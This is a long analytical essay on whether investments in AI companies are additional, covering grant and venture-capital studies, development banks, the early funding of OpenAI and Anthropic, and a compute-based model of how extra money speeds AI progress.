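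The two papers use different data, so together they do not show that the sacrificed returns achieved nothing. Rittenberg also argues that the paper by Cole and colleagues has several shortcomings and that nobody should act on its findings alone. Still, a foundation can't establish that it made a difference by pointing to its own losses, because a fund may earn less by choosing bad companies.

A market return also does not prove that *a* is zero. Oehmke and Opp assume that profit-seeking investors fund everything that should break even, but real investors make mistakes. Someone who understands an unusual AI company better than other investors do may provide money that nobody else would and still earn a good return. Such an investor should be able to explain what the others have missed.

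### What happened to companies that just missed a grant

The best measurements of additional funding come from settings where something close to chance decided who got the money. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, studied one such setting, the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies. The department runs competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants there will be, and a separate office sets the cut-off. On average, 11 companies apply and 1.7 win. A company just below the cut-off is probably much like one just above it, so its later results show what would have happened to the winner without the grant.

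*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) finds that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital. Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, reports a rise from 10% to 19%. The effects were stronger for companies short of finance.

In this case, *a* could be well above 1. Suppose the grant is $150,000, the most a company could get in the first stage in 2013, and a typical venture investment is $5 million, a figure chosen for illustration. Raising the chance of getting that investment by 9 percentage points adds $450,000 to the company's expected funding. If the grant replaced no other money, expected funding rises by $600,000 in total, so *a* is 4.

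Howell considers it unlikely that the grant worked only as a seal of approval, with the money itself mattering little. The distinction between approval and money is useful for AI, because a small investment from a respected researcher could attract other investors even if the company hardly needed the researcher's money.

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, follows more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013. It compares the effects of small and large grants:

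| Outcome | First grant (up to $150,000) | Second grant (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them | about 250% more | about 100% more |
| Employees | 19% more | no clear effect |
| Payroll | 29% more | no clear effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | no clear effect |
| Wages | 11% higher | no clear effect |

The second grant is several times larger but achieved much less per dollar. Even this result may still overstate its effect, because too few companies applied for second grants to compare only those near the cut-off, so the winners may have been better companies to begin with. The first grant also had less effect on companies that had won before, with each earlier award reducing its effect on patents by 20%. Companies with few other sources of money seem to have gained the most.

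These results concern single companies and don't show how much the whole industry gained. A venture fund that invests in a grant winner may have less to invest in a competitor. So *a* can be high for the company even if total investment in its field barely changes.

### What venture capital does to a whole industry

*Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) avoids part of this problem by comparing 20 US industries over three decades. Industries patented more when they received more venture capital. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate research and development spending, but it may have produced 8% of industrial innovations, nearly three times what its share of spending would suggest.

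Investors might also have put money into industries that were about to make discoveries anyway. Kortum and Lerner address this by using a 1979 Labor Department rule. NBER's *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation* explains that the rule freed pension funds to make large venture investments, and the supply of venture capital rose sharply. That increase had little to do with new inventions, so it helps to separate the effect of the money from the effect of better opportunities. The estimate is still sensitive to the method. NBER's summary, based on an earlier version of the research, attributes 15% of innovations to venture capital, almost twice the published figure.

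The 1979 change brought a new class of investors into the market. If pension funds as a group stopped funding AI, other investors might not have enough money to replace them. A single foundation leaving an oversubscribed round has no comparable effect. Venture capital as a whole can therefore matter even if *a* is near zero for almost every individual investor.

### Why development banks still don't know

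Development finance institutions are government-backed investors that fund companies in poorer countries, usually on commercial terms. They invest about $90 billion a year. Governments often ask them to prove that private investors would not have provided the money, and much the same question applies to a foundation that buys shares in an AI company at the market price.

Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, test whether such proof is possible. Researchers usually check how much total investment in a country rises when a development bank invests another dollar there. A rise of one dollar means the bank's money was fully additional, while no rise means the bank only replaced private investors. This measure is essentially *a* for a whole country, and past studies have found mixed results.

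Carter and colleagues test the approach on artificial data in which they know how additional the investments are. They make a list of projects, each with an expected return. Development banks choose projects within a set range of returns until they run out of money, and private investors then fund any remaining projects with returns above their own minimum. Changing the lower end of the banks' range makes the banks' investments more or less additional. A researcher then tries to estimate how additional the investments were, but sees only a rough measure of each project's expected return.

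Both the standard statistical methods and more sophisticated ones gave misleading answers. One of the sophisticated methods uses changes in a development bank's total budget and assumes they are unrelated to conditions in any one country. But the budget may grow because prospects have improved in a country where the bank invests heavily, and private investors respond to those prospects too.

Comparing individual projects funded by development banks and private investors did not solve the problem. The projects may look alike in the data even if private investors would have refused all of the banks' projects. They may also look very different because the banks funded all projects of a certain kind first, including many that private investors would have funded.

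Statements from the people involved are also weak evidence. A company looking for money has no duty to tell a development bank who else has offered it money. If a development bank leads a group of lenders, some official reporting methods count all the private money in the loan as money the bank attracted, without checking whether it did. A Center for Global Development blog post about the paper concludes that "we don't know the answer, and probably never will."

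Carter and colleagues suggest that investors use whatever circumstantial evidence they can find to estimate the probability that each investment is additional, then weigh that probability alongside the project's other merits. Carter worked for the UK's development finance institution when the paper came out, which might make him sympathetic to a standard that does not demand proof, but the simulations show why demanding proof would not produce it. A review of 86 evaluation reports from development banks, described in the European Evaluation Society's *Making Development Finance Count* (2025), found that additionality has no fixed benchmark.

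AI investors face the same difficulty. When a lab makes a breakthrough, many investors want to fund it at once, so its total funding rises along with each investor's contribution. This would happen even if every one of them were replaceable. Nobody has published a study of AI rounds like Howell's study of grants, and the size of her effects probably does not carry over from $150,000 grants to billion-dollar rounds. The pattern that money matters most to young companies with few alternatives seems more likely to hold. For any particular AI company, an investor has to use the probabilistic approach and ask who else was willing to fund it.

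### Replacement by type of AI investment

By late 2026, money was getting harder to find in some parts of the AI industry. *AI safety and financing worries multiply but everyone's still racing full speed* (Hof, 2026) reports that in October the chief executives of the chip companies Intel and Broadcom said capital was limiting AI expansion, while interest rates kept rising. In the same week, worries about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pushed down the shares of similar companies and their suppliers. But plenty of money was still available elsewhere, so *a* probably varied widely between kinds of investment.

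| Investment | If one small investor stays out | Evidence that would raise the estimate of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Late round of a leading lab | Other investors take the shares | The lab closes the round below its target |
| New lab with famous founders | Other investors take the shares | The investor committed before anyone else |
| Startup with unknown founders | The round may shrink or fail | Other funds have refused, and cash is running out |
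| Data-centre debt | Other lenders may charge more | Similar loans fail to sell, and builders cancel projects |
| Safety-tool startup | Ordinary funds may step in if customers pay | The product mainly helps people who don't pay for it |
| Share in an investment fund | The fund may reach its target anyway | The fund closes below its target |

*Late rounds of leading labs.* Hof reports that slower revenue growth at Anthropic might reduce the company's expected value at its IPO from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The offering in November was still heavily oversubscribed. A lower valuation means that the company gets less for each share, but investors may still want to buy more shares than are on offer. In such a round, *a* for $10 million is likely to be close to zero, though a small buyer's money could have been additional if investors had lost interest. The early rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic,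 when few investors knew the companies, need separate treatment.

A new lab with a famous founder can have no trouble raising money. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded the research lab Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By early December it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, normally a startup's small first round. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, describes the round as oversubscribed and lists two lead investors, four other firms and more than 200 individuals. The company had 43 staff, so it raised about $28 million per employee. According to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), its commercial plans were still undefined.

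Howell's finding about young companies does not apply well here, because Discovery Loop was young but not short of finance. Dean has an obvious interest in calling the round oversubscribed, but the long list of investors makes the claim plausible. Any one of the individual investors could probably have stayed out without reducing the total. The lead investors may have mattered more, since others often wait for a respected firm to commit and set the price, though another large firm might have been willing to lead. If the whole round had failed, the founders could have continued similar research at Google or another lab, so the loss to AI progress would have been smaller than the loss to the company.

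A startup with unknown founders may attract only one or two interested investors, and it may close if they refuse. This makes a high *a* more likely than for Discovery Loop, and the round is small enough for a foundation to fund entirely. But other investors may have refused for good reason, and many such companies fail even with the money. Another startup may also be working on the same idea. An investor can learn a lot by asking the founders which funds have turned them down, how many months of cash they have left, and what they would do with half the money. The investor needs to check the answers, because founders who want the investment have an incentive to exaggerate how much depends on it.

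Cheaper chips could make such companies less dependent on any one investor. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarises a report from early December that sellers were clearing their stocks of servers and that rental prices for chips were falling. The head of Luma AI, which develops its own models, welcomed the change as good for new labs that need many chips. A startup that can train its model for $6 million instead of $10 million may survive losing an investor, even if the same loss would have ended it a year earlier.

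*Data-centre debt.* Builders of data centres borrow large sums, and signs of tighter finance are clearest in this market. If a lender pulls out, the builder may have to accept a higher interest rate. On a $1 billion loan, an increase from 9% to 10% adds $10 million a year in interest, which could lead the builder to cancel a project that would barely have covered its costs. A small lender's *a* could therefore be much higher than that of a buyer in a popular share sale.

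The effect of a loan also depends on its timing. The banks that had trouble selling the $3.1 billion Nvidia-backed loan in December may already have promised the borrower its money. If so, an investor who buys part of that loan takes some of it off the banks' hands but gives the borrower nothing new. The purchase then helps AI companies only if it makes the banks more willing to lend again. A lender who joins before the banks commit is more likely to have made the project possible. Lending to the largest technology companies is less likely to make a difference, because they can usually find other lenders or pay from their profits.

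Some startups sell products that make AI safer and that customers are eager to buy. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in early December Mint Security raised $35 million and Rival Security raised $10 million. Mint's product protects companies that use AI agents. Businesses will pay for this protection because they bear the losses when an agent leaks their data, so ordinary venture funds have a reason to invest. A foundation that joins such a round may therefore replace a venture fund's money, even though the product is useful.

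When a startup tests models for dangers to the general public, most of the people it protects will never pay it, so its profits understate its value. The social profitability index favours this kind of company, provided that the investment leads to more or better testing. A foundation might also consider a grant, since waiting longer for a return won't help a startup that can't earn enough to repay its investors.

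*Funds.* Many foundations invest through funds that choose the companies for them, and replacement can then occur twice. A commitment is additional only if the fund would otherwise have been smaller, and the fund's own investments may replace other money as well. If every extra dollar in the fund is spread across the same companies, then:

*a* for the commitment = additional share in the fund × additional share of the fund's investments

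Suppose a foundation commits $10 million to a popular fund that has capped itself at $500 million. Other investors would have supplied that money, so the first factor is zero, and so is *a*. If the fund is struggling and the commitment makes it $10 million larger, the first factor is 1. But if the fund buys into crowded rounds where only a tenth of its money is additional, *a* is 0.1. For a struggling fund that supports startups other investors have refused, *a* might be 0.7 or more.

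One very large backer can matter more. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the Indian billionaire Azim Premji used his endowment to put $1.5 billion into the fifth fund of Premji Invest, which backs AI and hardware companies. Because the fund depends on his money, it would almost certainly have been smaller without it. Whether this leaves its portfolio companies with more money depends on which funding rounds it joins.

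## What the early funders of OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI and Anthropic now attract more investors than they need, but both began with money from a few rich people and foundations. If any investor in frontier AI had a large *a*, it was probably one of these early funders. Critics of AI development sometimes blame them for its speed, and several of the funders have replied that someone else would have provided the money. We can't observe what would have happened in 2017 or 2021 without them, so the evidence consists of announcements, share prices, court testimony and the memories of people who have a stake in how these investments are judged.

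### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In March 2017 it received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years to spend on anything. Open Philanthropy got no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and would oversee safety and governance with one other board member.

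OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. It thought extra money for OpenAI would probably do some good, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to OpenAI because it thought OpenAI was likely to be one of the most important organisations in the world if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for more work on future policy problems.

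Open Philanthropy therefore expected most of the benefit to come from its influence, *N*, and much less from the money itself. It also did not like being any organisation's main funder, so it was reassured that OpenAI had other large sources of income. A funder with that preference will tend to have a low *a*, because it picks organisations that others already support.

OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of the total. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the writer Ben Hoffman (2017) argued, less charitably, that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted the public support of a leading funder of AI safety. One reader objected that a pledge is not the same as money received. Hoffman replied that if the grant did make OpenAI substantially bigger, that would be worse, because he thought the lab increased the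 danger from AI.

Elon Musk, the best known of OpenAI's co-founders, put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths of that. Although the grant was only 3% of what donors had pledged, it was large compared with what one of the richest of them actually paid, so the 3% figure doesn't show that OpenAI could easily have done without the money.

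### Would OpenAI have raised the money anyway?

Some years later, people in an online discussion asked what the board seat had achieved. One of the grant's funders, apparently Moskovitz, replied after rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute because OpenAI had already been running for more than a year. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so would have moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Alternatively, the first donors might have given more. He hoped that the grant had, if anything, slowed OpenAI down.

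Others answered that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI would have survived without it. OpenAI might have had less money, or accepted worse terms from another investor. One of them asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had options that required giving up less. The funder said that young companies routinely give seats to major backers, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had treated the grant as an invitation to join in, which Open Philanthropy could decline without hard feelings.

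To put numbers on his account of the timing, suppose OpenAI was spending $40 million a year, so that the $30 million grant paid for nine months of work. Without the grant, OpenAI would have gone to investors nine months earlier. If it had raised the same large sum then, it could have expanded nine months sooner than it did. But if investors had turned it down, it might have lost two years. The two possibilities balance when the chance of being turned down is about 27% (0.27 × 24 months ≈ 0.73 × 9 months). The grant sped OpenAI up on average if the chance was higher than that, and slowed it if the chance was lower.

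The calculation favors the funder because it assumes that investors would have offered as much in 2018 as they did in 2019, when OpenAI had more to show them. A smaller round, just big enough to replace the grant, would have left the timetable about the same. This seems more likely than the grant having delayed OpenAI by many months.

The most interesting objection was about luck. Nobody in 2017 knew which experiments would work, and OpenAI needed an impressive result before a company like Microsoft would invest $1 billion. The objector compared the research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. A lab with more money is more likely to draw a winner before its cash runs out.

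In this model, the grant buys 30 draws. The chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. But the grant changes the outcome only if all of OpenAI's other draws lose, so its effect depends on how much other money OpenAI has. The effect also depends on *a*. If other donors would have replaced 80% of the grant, the grant adds only 6 draws.

| Draws OpenAI can afford without the grant | Chance of a winner | With 30 more draws (*a* = 1) | With 6 more draws (*a* = 0.2) |
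|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26.0% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 72.9% | 65.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion in pledges, the grant made no difference to its chance of success. If it could have collected only a tenth of that, the grant added 9.5 percentage points with no replacement and about 2 points with 80% replacement. Musk's $38 million suggests that the lower rows of the table overestimate how much of the pledged money OpenAI could have collected.

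The funder rejected the urn comparison. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had watched it raise several rounds with a good story and modest technical progress. On this view, when OpenAI's cash ran low, it needed only a result worth another $30 million, not $1 billion. He was probably right that OpenAI needed less progress to raise money than his critic supposed, though one company's experience is weak evidence.

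Luck in research also does not show that a funder was irreplaceable, because a different donor's $30 million would have bought the same 30 draws. The urn explains why a small sum might matter a great deal *if* nobody would have replaced it, so it helps in estimating *s*, the progress gained per additional dollar, but not *a*. For the grant itself, an *a* between 0.1 and 0.5 seems reasonable. The funder knew the people involved and their intentions, which favours the lower end, but he was also defending his own decision.

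The effect of the board seat is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that one director's influence is hard to establish. Another participant reported that an Open Philanthropy employee had said the seat led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept private. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but it has not published an answer, so outsiders have to take the benefit largely on trust.

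One defender of the grant thought the argument over dollars missed its larger effect, which was that it may have encouraged researchers worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI. The defender guessed that such researchers had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, while also doing useful safety work, and that the money's own effect was tiny by comparison. Most of them would have gone to OpenAI without the grant. But if its influence on hiring caused even 2% of a one-year speed-up, or about a week, that could easily exceed the effect of $30 million in a field that was soon spending billions.

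### Musk's donations in court

Musk has made the opposite claim to Moskovitz, that his early money built OpenAI. He sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports his testimony that he gave "$38 million of essentially free funding" and that OpenAI used it to create an $800 billion company. He asked for $134 billion in damages, about 3,500 times what he had given.

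The court never ruled on this claim. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The trial therefore produced sworn testimony about the early donations but no finding on what they were for or what they achieved.

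Reports disagree even on how much Musk gave OpenAI and when. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives the total as about $44 million, donated between 2015 and 2017. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* gives $38 million and places the last contribution four years before the lawsuit, or around 2020. The dates matter because Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. If his payments ended in 2017, the order of events fits Moskovitz's account, in which a lab that lacks a donor's money turns to investors sooner. If they continued until 2020, OpenAI lost less money when he left, and his departure is weak evidence for or against that account. In either case, OpenAI may have wanted more money than any group of donors would give, and would then have needed investors whether or not Musk stayed.

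Musk's $800 billion figure also includes what later investors, employees and customers contributed. Even if OpenAI would have failed without his $38 million, the same might be true of Open Philanthropy's grant or Microsoft's first investment, and we can't credit each of them with the whole company.

The case for a high *a* for Musk is stronger for the first months than for his later payments. In 2015 OpenAI had no results to show, and a famous co-founder could attract staff and other donors. But this argument rests on Musk's name and time at least as much as his money, so an investor who only provides money shouldn't expect the same effect.

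### Anthropic's first round

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Its first large funding round, a $124 million Series A, was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a philanthropic organisation.

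Tallinn has since replied to critics who ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic might even have got a higher valuation from them. In his view, the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive of venture funds to shape their early strategy. (He also gives his returns to AI safety, which is a separate defence.)

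People who tried to raise money for Anthropic remember it differently. Anj Midha, an early investor, introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists, and 21 said no, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of the same interview, adds that the founders had hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million. It also reports that most of the investors asked what GPT-3 was. GPT-3 was the OpenAI language model that several of the founders had built. The summary mistakenly places Amazon's later investment in this first round, so its other details may be unreliable.

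Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) supports Midha's general account. Anthropic had no public product and no revenue in 2021, and Daniela Amodei recalls that investors did not see AI as an exciting investment. Most traditional venture funds still stayed away in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous.

These accounts are partly compatible. Midha's 21 refusals show that most venture capitalists would not invest on the terms he presented, but a company needs only a few investors, and a lower share price might have changed some minds. Anthropic's founders could also have started with $50 million and raised more after their first results. But Tallinn's claim that the same sum was available, perhaps at a better price, is hard to reconcile with 21 refusals out of 22. It fits the market of 2021 much less well than the market of 2026, when Jeff Dean could raise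 $1.2 billion for a new lab.

Suppose an evaluator gives Tallinn's account and Midha's equal weight. If Tallinn is right, *a* for the safety-minded investors as a group was zero. If Midha is right, and venture funds would have replaced 30% of the money, *a* was 0.7. The average is 0.35, or about $43 million of the $124 million. For any one investor in the group, *a* was probably lower, because the others were rich enough to replace that investor's money. Tallinn may be an exception, since the others might have hesitated without someone to lead the round.

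Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, has said that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid seeming to approve of its plans. Anthropic survived without his money, as one would expect if a single small investor was replaceable. But this doesn't prove that he was, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have had slightly more money if he had invested.

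Some critics care more about who provided the money than about the money itself. They argue that well-known supporters of AI safety made Anthropic look legitimate to the researchers it wanted to hire. They also say the company could have lost much of its base of support if the AI safety community had refused to help start another lab. Tallinn accepts that pointing to such investors may have helped with early recruitment, though he is not sure. His concession deserves some weight because it goes against his own defence.

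The effect could have been large because the company was small. Anthropic had about 40 staff a year later, so four recruits who would otherwise have stayed away would have been a tenth of its workforce. A venture fund could have paid their salaries but might not have persuaded them to come. Whether their joining was good depends on what they worked on and whether one more lab made the competition between labs worse. The critic who pressed Tallinn hardest granted that refusing to help would have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost its influence over them.

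### FTX's $500 million

The largest early investment in Anthropic came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX. In April 2022 he led Anthropic's Series B, which raised $580 million according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. FTX supplied $500 million of it. Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues also invested.

FTX's shares carried no vote, so its effect on Anthropic came almost entirely through the money. Share prices give some idea of how replaceable that money was. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on corporate filings, lists these prices:

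| Round | Date | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $2.57 |
| Series B | April 2022 | $11.23 |
| Series C | May 2023 | $11.23 |

FTX paid more than four times the Series A share price 11 months later. By the Series C, another year later, ChatGPT had made language models famous and Anthropic had built an early version of its own chatbot, Claude, but the investors, led by Spark Capital, paid no more per share than FTX had. Forbes reports that Yasmin Razavi, the Spark partner behind the deal, had to write two long memos to persuade her colleagues. If this was the most that investors would pay in 2023, few would have invested $500 million at the same price in 2022.

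The flat price has other possible explanations. Technology shares fell during 2022, and FTX went bankrupt that November, leaving a large block of Anthropic shares that its administrators were bound to sell. Both would have lowered the price buyers offered in 2023. Without FTX's money, Anthropic could also have accepted a lower price in 2022. If that had brought in $200 million from other investors, FTX's *a* was 0.6, and Anthropic would have had $300 million less to spend over the next year.

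That would have been a serious loss, since Anthropic's announced rounds up to then totalled $704 million. (Forbes gives $1.1 billion, which is about what Anthropic would have raised by selling every share it had authorised.) Forbes reports that the early money was enough to build a first version of Claude but not to train it fully to compete with ChatGPT. With $300 million less, Anthropic might have had a weaker model to show Spark, or none. FTX is therefore a better candidate for a high *a* than Open Philanthropy or Tallinn, even though Anthropic was better established by the time FTX invested.

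The later sale of FTX's stake had no such effect. In March 2024 the bankrupt estate sold two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for about $880 million. Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* reports that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund bought $500 million of them, and the trading firm Jane Street nearly $100 million. The Ford Foundation was among the smaller buyers (Unchained, 2024). Lazurek's (2024) *FTX Sells Remaining Anthropic Shares for $450 Million* reports that the estate sold its last 15 million shares that June at $30 each, bringing the total to $1.3 billion.

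All of this money went to FTX's customers and other creditors, and none to Anthropic. The resale may have left Anthropic with slightly less money. Notice lists one set of new Anthropic shares, the Series D-3, at $30 each, the same price the estate charged. An investor who wanted a stake in Anthropic could be equally happy with old or new shares. If some of the buyers who paid the estate $1.3 billion would otherwise have bought new shares, and nobody took their place, Anthropic raised less than it would have without the resale. If Anthropic already had all the investors it wanted, the resale did no harm.

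### Stronger evidence than memory

Almost everyone who has described these events gains from a particular answer. Tallinn and the funder of the OpenAI grant were replying to people who blamed them for speeding up AI, so a low *a* helps their case. Midha and Razavi are professional investors, who look far-sighted if everyone else said no. Musk was asking for $134 billion. But these people also know the most about what happened, so an evaluator should still use their accounts, but give more weight to what they say against their own interest.

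Hindsight also distorts honest memories. Now that Anthropic is so valuable, it is easy to believe that somebody would have funded it anyway. Investors who succeeded are also more likely to appear on podcasts than those who backed failed labs, so the public record contains more stories of early money that turned out to matter.

Documents from the time would help with both problems. Cash forecasts from OpenAI in 2017 would show how soon it needed more money. Anthropic's unsigned offers from 2021 would show whether venture funds were willing to invest at a lower price, and the refusals would show whether they objected to the price or to the whole idea. Razavi's memos, written before anyone knew the outcome, must explain why her partners hesitated. The jury in the Musk trial saw some material of this kind, including the personal journal of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

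Legal filings are more reliable than interviews on the points they cover, because companies can be sued over false statements in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public, sets out who can vote and who receives the money from the sale. But the filing is meant to inform people buying shares, so Anthropic had no reason to list the investors who would have invested five years earlier if the early funders had not.

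A natural experiment, in which a lab lost a funder for reasons unrelated to its own prospects, would be better still. Musk's departure is a poor example because he left over a conflict with Tesla's AI work and had his own opinions about OpenAI's direction. FTX's collapse is more promising because it had nothing to do with the quality of the companies it backed. Researchers could compare startups that were expecting FTX's money in November 2022 with similar startups that had already received it, and see how much the first group raised elsewhere. Only a few of those companies would be AI labs. All of them were also looking for money in a bad year for technology investment, so the results would probably overstate how hard it is to replace a funder in a boom.

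## From extra money to faster AI progress

An investor like FTX may leave an AI company with more money, but that money speeds up AI only through what the company buys with it. The days of progress gained per additional dollar, *s*, depend mainly on how much computing power the dollar adds and how fast computing power is already growing. At late-2026 spending levels, a lasting increase that starts at $1 billion a year probably brings progress across the industry forward by less than a day. Shortages of chips and electricity reduce the gain further.

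### What the extra dollar buys

AI companies spend more on compute than on everything else combined. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers that had just gone public, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
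|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

AI companies use research compute for much more than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. Most of an extra research dollar therefore helps a company find better methods, which it can use in a larger training run.

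A company may not divide an extra dollar the way it divides its whole budget. Anthropic's customers paid it $4.5 billion in 2025, which more than covered the $2.7 billion of compute that served them. Investors paid for what revenue did not cover, mostly research and staff. Excluding the compute that served customers, 59% of Anthropic's spending went to research compute. The research share may have risen since. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's registration statement to show that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder includes research, free users and the staff's own use of the models.

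The company may also leave the extra dollar in the bank. By late October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It also had commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Reserves of that size may help Anthropic sign long contracts, but another $10 million would hardly have changed how many chips it used that autumn. By contrast, a startup with four months of cash would spend the same sum almost at once.

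### How compute makes AI more capable

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how compute affects AI progress. It measures progress by *time horizon*, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

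Their model has two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* is a multiplier for algorithms. If better algorithms double *A*, a company can get the same model from half as much compute. *F* can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how research improves the algorithms:

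d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If *E* grows at a steady rate, this ratio approaches a constant, so *A*^β ends up growing as fast as *E*^λ, and algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take months rather than years, because compute is growing so fast.

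The two equations together give:

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The last step assumes that a company increases its training compute and its experiment compute by the same percentage.

If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates for six years, which would be unlikely if γ had been changing. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since anything else that grew steadily over the same period, such as the number of researchers, could have contributed.

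Whitfill and colleagues also tested the first equation directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are model families that each come in several sizes built with nearly the same algorithms. If *A* is fixed and γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, with the same slope for both families. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on standard tests and fitted one slope to 30 data points. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences in level between families and tests (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

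The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. One reason may be that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest to make full use of its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well. This raised the R² to 0.949. They estimate that γ is about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

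The fit is good across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the evidence comes from only two families, and the paper doesn't treat it as decisive. The test also can't check the second equation, because the algorithms are fixed within each family. An investor has more reason to worry about that equation, since most research compute goes into finding better algorithms.

### What slower compute growth would do

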